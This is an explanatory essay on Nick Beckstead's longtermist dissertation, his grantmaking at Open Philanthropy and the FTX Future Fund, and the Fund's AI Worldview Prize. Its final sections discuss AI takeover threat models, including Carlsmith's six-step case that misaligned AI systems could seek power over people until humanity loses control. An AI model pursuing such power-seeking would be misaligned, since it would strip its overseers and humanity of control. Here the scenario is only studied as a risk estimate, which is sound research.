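# Nick Beckstead's longtermist philosophy and the FTX Future Fund

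## Beckstead's path from philosophy to running the Future Fund

Nick Beckstead (born 1985) is an American philosopher and grantmaker who now works on AI policy. His doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Rutgers University, 2013), was an early book-length defence of longtermism. In 2022 he ran the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In between, he spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with its own methods and approach to risk, so some of what looks like his philosophy's influence on the fund may have come from his former employer.

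Effective altruism, the movement in which all this took place, tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Its members support causes as different as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and AI safety. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future should be a main priority, or the main one, when trying to do good. Many effective altruists are not longtermists.

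Longtermists worry most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. To compare a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe with a near-certain smaller good, effective altruists usually use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain.

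### From epistemology to the far future

Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, then went to Rutgers, at first to work on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and good reasoning. In Wiblin's interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he recalled that much of the field focused on analysing what knowledge is, which did not help him reason better. He had also read the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer as an undergraduate and felt he ought to be doing something useful. After reading a biography of Paul Farmer, the founder of the medical charity Partners in Health, he felt unexcited about his own future and went looking for people who shared his values.

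Around 2009, Beckstead was taking a class with Peter Singer, who put him in touch with GiveWell, which researches charities. He also got to know Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. A colleague recommended a paper by Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, which led Beckstead to Bostrom's argument about "astronomical waste", the enormous value that would be lost if humanity never reached a large and flourishing future. He thought many steps in the argument were debatable and made them the subject of his dissertation, which Larry Temkin supervised. He concluded that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important.

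According to his biography on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Beckstead also co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can and pledged half his post-tax income, until retirement, to the most cost-effective organisations fighting poverty in the developing world. Wiblin asked him about the tension between this pledge and his longtermism, and Beckstead admitted that there had been some. While he was writing his defence of longtermism, it had felt "a bit crazy" to stake his life on a small probability of an enormous good, particularly when he had not yet thoroughly checked the claims about AI and space colonisation behind it. He also hoped that a bigger effective altruism movement would end up helping with existential risk anyway.

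He spent one summer visiting Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and another as an intern at GiveWell. He then returned to the institute as a research fellow, his first job after the doctorate, and stayed for almost two years.

### Open Philanthropy

Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as one of its first employees. The organisation advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and chose causes by how important a problem is, how little money it already attracts, and how much a funder can do about it. On 18 November 2025 the organisation announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

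He led the creation of two of its programmes, one for scientific research and one for supporting the effective altruism movement, and by 2020 he oversaw a substantial part of its work on global catastrophic risks. Little of this job depended on longtermism, as the science programme shows. Beckstead told Wiblin that its biggest bets had been Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, a neuroscience laboratory at MIT, and Target Malaria, a research group working on gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic alteration that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it spreads through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Target Malaria hoped to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in sub-Saharan Africa.

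The May 2017 grant was $17.5 million over four years. It paid for training, ecological studies and regulatory work, which the Gates Foundation, the project's main funder, had only partly funded. Open Philanthropy's *Target Malaria* (2017) argues that because malaria was killing about 1,700 people a day in the region, a working gene drive that arrived one day sooner might save up to 1,700 lives. The staff cut this estimate to a tenth because release was perhaps ten years off, deaths were already falling, and the technology might fail or never win approval. They assumed that bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation would prevent one death for every $7,500, so this grant and a related one of $1.2 million could have prevented about 2,500 deaths if spent on nets. At 170 lives a day, the gene drive grants would do as well if they brought the technology forward by 15 days, and ten times as well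 at 150 days. The staff roughly guessed that the grants would bring it forward by a few months.

That expected-value calculation states every input, however uncertain. No similar calculation accompanied the $1,995,425 that Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute in March 2017, a grant Beckstead investigated himself. About £1 million of it raised the institute's unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, so that it could make job offers without waiting for the next academic grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records his reasons, which are mostly judgments about people. He thought Bostrom was an unusually original thinker and that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis to date of the risks from advanced AI. He saw more output from Bostrom as a key potential benefit of the grant.

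The reservations on the same page are in tension with this. Bostrom accounted for a large share of the institute's most impactful work, but that work already had funding, and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Extra money might therefore achieve much less per pound than earlier money had. Open Philanthropy also thought the institute's technical grasp of machine learning was somewhat limited. It went ahead because it knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI. Beckstead was also assessing his own former employer. Open Philanthropy records that he later investigated four grants totalling $9,420,000 to Redwood Research, then a new organisation doing technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

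### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy had a policy that covered both the long odds and the close ties, written by its leader, Holden Karnofsky, rather than by Beckstead. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures, and said the organisation was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He argued that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder should have no fixed preference for safe or risky grants.

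He nevertheless expected the risky grant to be the better choice often. Some of philanthropy's greatest successes began as long shots. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and the private funding behind the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists also don't need a profit or wide public approval, so they can fund what companies and governments will not.

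Karnofsky drew some uncomfortable rules from this. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence before funding something, and it would not defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Nor would it put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since the people best placed to spot a neglected idea are often friends of those who hold it. As safeguards, staff had to disclose such ties to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, and ask how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. They also had to know the field deeply or trust someone who did.

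An example of the policy is Open Philanthropy's October 2017 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit doing mathematical work on AI risk. Most of its technical advisers had left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it still gave $3.75 million over three years after one outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed part of the work very favourably. Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, partly because it was so unlike other work on AI safety.

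Beckstead worked under this policy for years, but he did not think a large potential payoff was enough by itself. His clearest statement of this concerns meat grown from animal cells. He and a scientific consultant spent perhaps a couple of hundred hours studying it and could not find a way to make it cheaply enough. Scientists with no stake in the field were very sceptical. Beckstead told Wiblin that many effective altruists doubted the decision not to fund it. He expected some people to argue that so high a payoff justified the money anyway, and he replied that a funder who wants moonshots should ask "what are the best moonshots you should be doing?" Plant-based meat looked like the better bet. He added that he was not sure he had made the right decision.

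 His test was comparative: a huge payoff did not earn a project money if other long shots had better odds.

### What he thought in 2017

By the time of the interview, Beckstead ranked advanced AI and engineered pandemics as the most pressing catastrophic risks, because both seemed among the most likely to derail civilisation and few philanthropists funded work on either. He worried that people might lose control of a powerful AI system whose goals differed from their intentions, or might keep control and use it to concentrate power in a few hands. Each danger could worsen the other, since groups that fear a rival's advantage have less patience for solving the control problem. Effective altruists had mostly discussed the technical side, and Open Philanthropy was struggling to find people to work on the political side. Beckstead did not expect such AI within a couple of decades, but thought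 the possibility important enough to prepare for.

Beckstead had also moved away from broad approaches, which improve the future through general progress such as better education or forecasting, and towards targeted ones, which work on a specific threat. For a time he had waited for better-informed people to produce a "secret argument" that AI mattered less than it seemed, but he mostly didn't hear one. Broad work also had plenty of backers already.

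He still had some sympathy for it, and guessed that faster economic growth was good for the long run, partly because prosperous societies seem more peaceful. He reasoned that faster growth shortens exposure to dangers that accumulate every year, such as nuclear war, but leaves less time to prepare for dangers that arrive with a new technology. He told Wiblin that reasonable people could disagree.

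### The Future Fund

In November 2021 Beckstead left to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its Future Fund launched on 28 February 2022 with a team of Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined later. Most of the money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out at age 20 to earn as much as he could in order to give it away. Three of his business associates, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions.

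In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) promised at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The higher figure is more than twice what Open Philanthropy's main donors gave in an average year over the decade to 2025. The team wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Beckstead had raised a related concern in 2017, when he complained that effective altruism had no scalable use for large numbers of people.

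The money went out by three routes:

- Regranting gave outside people budgets from which they recommended grants, which the fund then screened.
- The open call invited anyone to apply by 21 March, and drew about 1,700 applications.
- Staff-led grants were those that the team found and investigated itself.

The team treated the first two as experiments. Its main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money on a large scale, and it expected to learn from failures as well as successes. Open Philanthropy had usually picked a cause, hired or trained someone to know it well, and relied on that person's judgment. The Future Fund also sought a few very large successes, but it left much of the searching to people outside its small staff.

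The experiment ended after less than a year, when FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Beckstead and his colleagues resigned. He then worked as a consultant and as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, before co-founding the Secure AI Project. As its chief executive, he develops and promotes policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. He is now working on the political side of the problem, where he had found too few people in 2017.

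## The argument that the far future matters most

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, called his conclusion the Main Thesis. From a global perspective, he wrote, what matters most is to do whatever has the best expected effect on how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. By "descendants" he meant any valuable successors, human or not. His "rough future-shaping argument" for this has five steps:

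1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would shape that future, in expectation, to a degree that is not ridiculously small. (Making it one millionth better is enough.)
4. If the future is worth that much and people can shape it to that degree, then what matters most is doing what is best for its long-run development.
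5. So that is what matters most.

The fifth step follows from the others, so a critic has to reject one of the first four.

When Beckstead called something good or important, he was talking only about its consequences for the world. He set aside how much the present generation must sacrifice, what people owe to their families, and questions of justice. He also didn't want everyone to think about the far future all the time, since a trader can earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade. He wrote that he didn't have "great confidence" in the thesis, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

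Beckstead kept to this thesis in his 2019 chapter "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future". In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill name his dissertation as a precedent, but say that their own case works on a much broader range of moral and empirical views. They also add a new argument about what people ought to do, a question Beckstead had left alone. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, attribute the same thesis to Beckstead's dissertation and his 2019 chapter, and think the standard argument for longtermism supports only a rather minimal form of the view. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue that the standard case is more robust for institutions than for individuals, which fits Beckstead's emphasis on the world's priorities.

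### Four assumptions

To defend the second step, Beckstead imagined a computer program that estimates how good a possible history of the world is. It cuts the history into long periods, such as centuries, scores each one, and combines the scores. He needed four assumptions about how this should work:

- Additionality: a period with "standard good things" in it, such as people with good lives in a well-organised society, is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
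- Period Independence: by and large, what one period adds to the value of the whole does not depend on how other periods go.
- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Given these assumptions, the value of the future is the sum of the values of its centuries. If an average century is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is *v* times the expected number of centuries.

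Under Period Independence, one century can still cause good or bad things in the next, but a history gains no extra value from its overall shape, such as steady improvement. To support Temporal Impartiality, Beckstead borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. A 5% annual discount rate would imply that the earlier injury is over a hundred times worse, which is hard to believe.

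The assumptions are much weaker than total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. They don't imply what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Someone could accept them and still hold, for instance, that a life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold.

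### The arithmetic

The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. Beckstead thought it overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting that long below 1% or above 99%, and he used 1% to be conservative. Some stars will burn for as long as 100 trillion years, and a civilisation spread across many of them would be very hard to destroy. He therefore gave humanity a further 1% chance of settling space and lasting to the end, if it gets through the first billion years:

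1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years

(The dissertation first gives this sum as 10 trillion by mistake, but later gives it correctly.) Ten billion years is 100 million centuries. If those centuries are on average as good as the last one, the expected future is worth 100 million times as much as the last century.

He then compared a dramatic worldwide victory over present problems with cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million. The victory might make this century go twice as well, which is worth one extra century. The cut in risk adds a millionth of 10 billion years, which is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. By this calculation, which leaves aside the victory's ripple effects, the cut in risk is 100 times better.

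Beckstead thought humanity had already reduced existential risk by at least one in a million by scaling back nuclear arsenals, tracking asteroids and setting up disease surveillance. He did not estimate how much any of these measures had reduced the risk. Asteroid tracking alone would barely reach that figure, since he put the chance of a strike by a 10-kilometre asteroid at about one in a million per century to begin with.

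Nearly all of the total also comes from space settlement. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years gives 10 million expected years, and the same reduction in risk is worth only ten years, a tenth as much as the worldwide victory. Beckstead would answer that he deliberately set both 1% figures low. But he defended the second mainly by saying that it would be unreasonable to be confident in the opposite, and a person can be very unsure about something and still give it less than a 1% chance.

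### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the expected length of the future in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value and total utilitarian population ethics for the sake of argument. He questions a pair of beliefs that many longtermists hold together: that existential risk is very high this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

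He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value, because the next century is just as dangerous. On the same model, cutting this century's risk by one in a million (from 20% to 19.9999%) is worth a little over four hours of civilisation, compared with Beckstead's figure of 10,000 years.

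Assuming that life keeps improving does little to strengthen the argument. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. The argument would be stronger if the "time of perils" hypothesis were true, meaning that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* treats this hypothesis as the best way to save the argument, but finds it poorly supported.

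Beckstead had relied on something like it. He reasoned that if a long future is possible at all, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk per century is extremely small, perhaps through better political institutions or surveillance technology. He did not need this to be likely. His two 1% figures amount to a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity becomes safe enough to last, whereas the simple model sets that chance at zero. A critic who wants to bring his total down to four centuries has to be almost certain that the danger will never pass, and it is hard to see what could justify that certainty. But this reply places over 99% of the expected future in a one-in-10,000 scenario, so the argument depends on letting small probabilities of enormous value dominate.

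### Objections from population ethics

Person-affecting views conflict with Additionality. On these views, "extra" people, such as those who will exist only if we make a certain choice, count for less than others or not at all. If they don't count at all, the loss of all future generations matters only through its effects on people who would exist anyway.

The main argument for person-affecting views is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A child who is never born is not worse off for it, so having a happy child does not, in itself, make the world better. Beckstead replied that, by the same reasoning, having a child who will only suffer does not make the world worse, which hardly anyone believes.

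Some philosophers therefore count the bad lives of extra people but ignore the good ones. Beckstead thought this view gave its worst results in cases of extinction. Suppose nearly everyone in the future would have an excellent life, but a very small percentage would have a disease that made life not worth living. On this view, it would be better if no one existed. Or suppose everyone agrees to have no more children and is slightly better off as a result. On this view, there would be nothing to regret, but Beckstead, following his supervisor Larry Temkin, thought a great deal would be lost.

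A moderate view gives extra people a reduced weight. Suppose good lives get a weight of 5% and bad lives get full weight, and a mother's child would have a 95% chance of a flourishing life (+100) and a 5% chance of a miserable one (−100). The prospect is worth 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so she should prefer a child whose life is certain to be neutral, which seems wrong. Beckstead added that shaping the far future would still be very important at a weight of 1%. On his own figures the comparison would be close, because 100 extra centuries at 1% are worth one century, the same as making this century twice as good.

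His preferred view, which counts everyone equally, also faces an awkward case, in which a philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. On this view, the second option seems better because the children would gain sight and everything else in life. Beckstead admitted that this is hard to believe, but found it easier to accept than the extinction cases.

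Most of Beckstead's case against person-affecting views consists of intuitions about strange examples. This is in some tension with his second chapter, where he told readers to trust their moral intuitions less. He defended his approach by saying that he compared how each view did across a range of cases instead of rejecting one over a single counterexample, though he granted that whoever picks the cases can bias the result.

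Beckstead later looked for a version of the argument that didn't need the disputed premise that it is good to create extra people. He wrote in an online comment that the argument can work without it, and in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project he argued that if humanity survives, it is important that its future goes as well as possible, roughly in proportion to the number of people expected to live in it. This version makes a good case for improving the lives of future people but gives less reason to ensure that future people exist.

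The other objection from population ethics is to Period Independence. After enough good centuries, further ones may matter less, or there may be a cap on the value they can add. Beckstead answered with a story he called "Our Surprising History". World leaders decide to build an asteroid defence system for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a now inaccessible part of the universe planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people lived wonderful lives long ago. The leaders conclude that the defence system matters much less because the universe has already had plenty of value. Their conclusion looks absurd, but it would follow from a low enough cap.

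The objector has some intuitive support, since settling one last planet for a billion years seems less important if civilisation has already lasted 100 trillion years than if it has lasted one billion. Beckstead suspected that people were wrongly judging by proportions, as when participants in an experiment preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. An objector could also keep the cap and answer the story by telling decision-makers to ignore whatever they can't affect, including the distant past. Beckstead found it strange that people trying to do good should not simply choose the best overall outcome, but he did not show that this reply fails. He also answered that a cap makes little difference if humanity won't come near it for hundreds of trillions of years.

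### Trajectory changes

Beckstead pictured the world's "trajectory" as a set of graphs that plot wealth, technology, happiness, science and so on over time. (Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, later used a single curve, where the area beneath it is the value of the future.) Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, the fairly predictable good it does in the short run. It may also speed up development, because the child becomes a more productive adult and the world moves along its path slightly faster. A trajectory change alters the path itself. Edison's invention of the light bulb is an example of speeding up development, because someone else would have invented it if he hadn't. The US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been written differently and is now hard to change.

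In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had already argued that even utilitarians should care more about the safety of technological development than its pace. Beckstead agreed that speed was worth less in itself, since it might gain humanity a few decades, while a small cut in risk might gain 10,000 years. But he rejected Maxipok, the rule Bostrom drew from this, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. A lasting improvement in values or social norms might make the whole future a millionth better without averting any catastrophe. By Beckstead's arithmetic, that is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by one in a million, and it might be much easier. He concluded that people should look for positive trajectory changes in general, including preventing a catastrophe. Some later writing, such as *Past and future trajectory changes*, uses the term only for improvements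 other than preventing a catastrophe.

Bostrom replied in 2013 that his concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines this defence in detail and supports Beckstead's position. It gives the example of a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but make civilisation 5% worse for ever. Under Maxipok, creating this government would be the right choice, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what a safe future would be worth.

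The paper gives two main reasons to expect futures in between. People in power may learn what is good and not care, and groups with very different values may divide up the resources of space. A defender of Maxipok can still object that the effects of smaller changes will fade over time. This was a weak point in the dissertation. Its examples of lasting influence, such as the Constitution and the rise of Christianity, go back at most a couple of millennia, but the argument needs effects that last for millions of years or more. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first owners of star systems might be able to defend them for good. According to the paper, such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If that is right, Beckstead's conclusion is considerably stronger than it was in 2013, but the support comes from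 later thinking about AI and space.

### Broad or targeted?

These arguments do not determine what to fund. Beckstead described a spectrum from very targeted approaches, such as stopping an asteroid, to very broad ones, such as better education for talented young people, and said nobody knew where on it the best opportunities were.

Beckstead gave a speculative calculation to show why broad work might matter. He assumed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that it would become a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this would cause extinction. He also assumed that getting through the same stage of development a year sooner would make war between these powers 1% less likely. The risk of extinction would then fall by one in 100 million, adding 100 expected years, far more than the year saved. He accepted that someone else might make an equally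 good calculation and get minus 100, but he doubted that the effects would cancel out.

After considering ripple effects, Beckstead came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important relative to other causes than he had believed, because he expected it to do little to shape the far future. He also wrote that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich ones, where there is more innovation and workers are more productive. He now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

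Critics of longtermism, including the philosopher Émile Torres, have quoted this passage as evidence that the view favours people who are already well off. The qualification that other things are equal is important because they rarely are. A life usually costs far less to save in a poor country. But the qualification doesn't remove the objection, because the comparison still ranks saving lives partly by what the survivors will produce. The inference also assumes that faster innovation is good for the far future, although Beckstead's own calculation had left open whether faster development would raise or lower existential risk.

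Beckstead thought his argument would change people's priorities most if the best opportunities turned out to be targeted. He left the questions that would decide this to later research, including which existential risks are largest and whether people can prepare for them at an acceptable cost.

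## How the argument became funding priorities, and why AI came first

When Beckstead finished his dissertation, he had not worked out what a longtermist should fund. Muehlhauser asked him what he wished he had included (*Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, 2013), and he named, among other things, a fuller account of how accepting the argument should change people's altruistic choices. He had kept this short partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy". He took up the question that July in a talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013).

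Nine years later the Future Fund had ten areas of interest, which included both broad and targeted approaches. AI and biorisk are targeted. "Empowering exceptional people" is close to the dissertation's example of a very broad approach, better education for talented young people. Economic growth is what the dissertation called speeding up development. Beckstead had also suggested improving science and the political system and spreading humanitarian values, because nobody can predict which small changes will last. The fund's work on "epistemic institutions" (those that help a society form accurate beliefs) and on "values and reflective processes" is similar. Great power relations are between broad and targeted, since a war between major powers is a specific danger that would make many others worse. Effective altruism is also in between, since the nearest thing to it in the dissertation is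 promoting norms that stress the importance of future generations, which Beckstead called moderately broad and moderately targeted.

The list closely fits the dissertation, but this is weak evidence that the dissertation produced it, because almost any priority would fit on a spectrum that runs from asteroids to education. Open Philanthropy had also funded several of these areas for years. When a forum user asked what the new fund would add, Beckstead replied that its work was "highly continuous with Open Phil's work" and that the two had a very similar worldview.

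### What Beckstead said about priorities

Another user noticed economic growth on the list and pointed out that effective altruists usually preferred targeted work. Beckstead replied on the forum that the fund had "a more robust interest in neglected existential risks, such as AI and bio" (*All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*). He thought growth was also good from a longtermist point of view and wanted to see what people would propose. He added that the areas were not in order of priority and that the team disagreed about what the order should be.

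The Future Fund had no specialist staff for any area and kept its focus broad "for now". Its stated reason was that it did not know how many good projects it would find in each area and wanted to learn. In 2013 Beckstead had given Muehlhauser a different reason for spreading effort, though he had not thought it through. He said that even someone who mostly believes the far future matters overwhelmingly may have to allow for other moral views and avoid putting too much into a single concern.

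The dissertation's influence is clearer in what Beckstead said about animals. A user asked why the fund's mission left out non-human sentient beings. He replied that the fund did count them morally, but wrote about humanity because the human trajectory was the main thing people could influence for the long-run benefit of both humans and non-humans. The fund would pay for animal welfare work only where there was a good case that it was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. He had reasoned the same way about factory farming in 2013 and was now applying the conclusion to the fund's budget.

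### The missing premise

Beckstead wrote little about AI in the parts of his dissertation where readers would expect it. In the introduction, he lists catastrophic climate change, future bioterrorism, nuclear war and "dangerous future technologies" as threats to civilisation, but does not mention AI. The bibliography contains no work devoted to AI. He cites a chapter on cognitive biases by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, from the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but not Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI in the same book. When Muehlhauser interviewed him, Beckstead mentioned AIs only as possible successors to humanity, whose great numbers might make the future more valuable.

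The 2013 argument therefore gives a reason to care about substantial existential risks from any source. The case for putting AI first also depends on three empirical claims that population ethics cannot establish: that AGI may arrive soon enough to be worth preparing for, that it could well cause an existential catastrophe, and that money spent now can make this less likely.

By 2022 Beckstead held views on the sizes of the risks that he described as similar to those in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Anyone who accepts those numbers and the dissertation's argument will put AI and pandemics at the top, unless those risks turn out to be much harder to reduce than the others.

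### Beckstead's odds

Beckstead published his own numbers on 23 September 2022, when the fund announced its AI Worldview Prize. The announcement called AI the development most likely to dramatically alter humanity's trajectory this century and "one of our top funding priorities". It described the dangers of losing control over AI systems and of concentrating power in whoever leads in AI, both of which had worried Beckstead in 2017.

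Loss of control was the only risk for which Beckstead gave odds. He put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe at 15%, if AGI arrived by 2070. He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. By AGI he meant AI with an economic effect comparable to that of computer programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He also counted AI that caused human extinction, even if it had not transformed the economy first. He was willing to bet either way at these odds, and he stressed that they were his own and not necessarily those of his team or its funders.

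The 15% leaned on a report from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six claims about what will happen by 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People become able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks (65%).
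2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that reliably behave as intended are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power over people in harmful ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has lost power altogether (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Beckstead's question assumes that AGI exists, which roughly assumes the first claim, and the probabilities of the other five multiply to about 8%. His own estimate is 15%, nearly twice that. He found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable" and the final figure perhaps somewhat low, but did not say which probabilities he would raise.

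Beckstead blended several rough models to estimate when AGI would arrive. He had long thought that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do. Tom Davidson's 2021 report, which estimates the chance of AGI from general considerations before looking at the details of the technology, gave about an 8% chance by 2036. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Beckstead had reached a similar view, which he summed up as "I dunno", spread over many orders of magnitude. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had changed his view much.

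He expected AGI to be about twice as likely to arrive in a given year now as in a year at the end of the century, since the growth in computing power and other inputs would probably slow. This fits his figures, because a yearly chance that starts at about 1% and falls steadily to half that by 2100 adds up to roughly 20% by 2043 and 60% by the end of the century.

Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson all worked at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead's former employer. Beckstead said he cited its reports so heavily because he thought they were great work and knew them well. The empirical premises that the dissertation lacked thus came largely from Open Philanthropy's research.

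Some forecasts have since moved much earlier. MacAskill, Beckstead's colleague at the fund, later told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. But "human-level" describes what an AI system can do, while Beckstead's definition requires a transformation of the economy or something equally drastic, which might take longer.

### Paying people to change his mind

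The prize was for anyone who could show that these odds were badly wrong. Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not examined enough. He thought it was "really possible" that the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. He strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and the fund could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars depending on the answer.

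| Claim | Beckstead's odds | $500,000 for moving them to | $1.5 million for moving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

There were also $200,000 prizes for a new standard reference on any of these questions or a standard critique of his position. Smaller prizes, down to $15,000, would go to the most useful of the other entries. Entrants had three months to submit their work.

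The fund would judge the entries itself, and Beckstead saw that people might doubt whether a funder that had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. He therefore arranged for the company Good Judgment to choose a second panel made up of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the largest prizes, that person would still get at least $200,000. The panel was a real check on the fund, although Beckstead noted that superforecasters had proved themselves only on questions about the near future.

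Many commenters were sceptical. Guy Raveh found it odd to offer so much for changing one person's views rather than for work that would persuade many people. Another user said it was hard to write an entry without knowing which beliefs drove the 15%. Beckstead pointed to his remarks on Carlsmith and invited people to explain how the six probabilities should differ.

A more awkward complaint was that experts had already criticised the research he relied on, apparently to little effect. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of several reports, including one by Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. One commenter collected the critical passages, in which the economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of such growth at "Like 0% low" and the philosophers Hájek and Strasser objected that Davidson's estimate for AGI was far too precise for such vague inputs. Five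 people reviewed the growth report, and the two who found little to disagree with were a forecaster and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who by then worked at the Future Fund. Others replied that the reviews were kinder overall than the quotations suggested, and that objecting to false precision doesn't show that an estimate is too high. Those points are fair, but potential entrants still had reason to wonder what sort of argument would persuade the Fund if the reviewers' criticisms had not.

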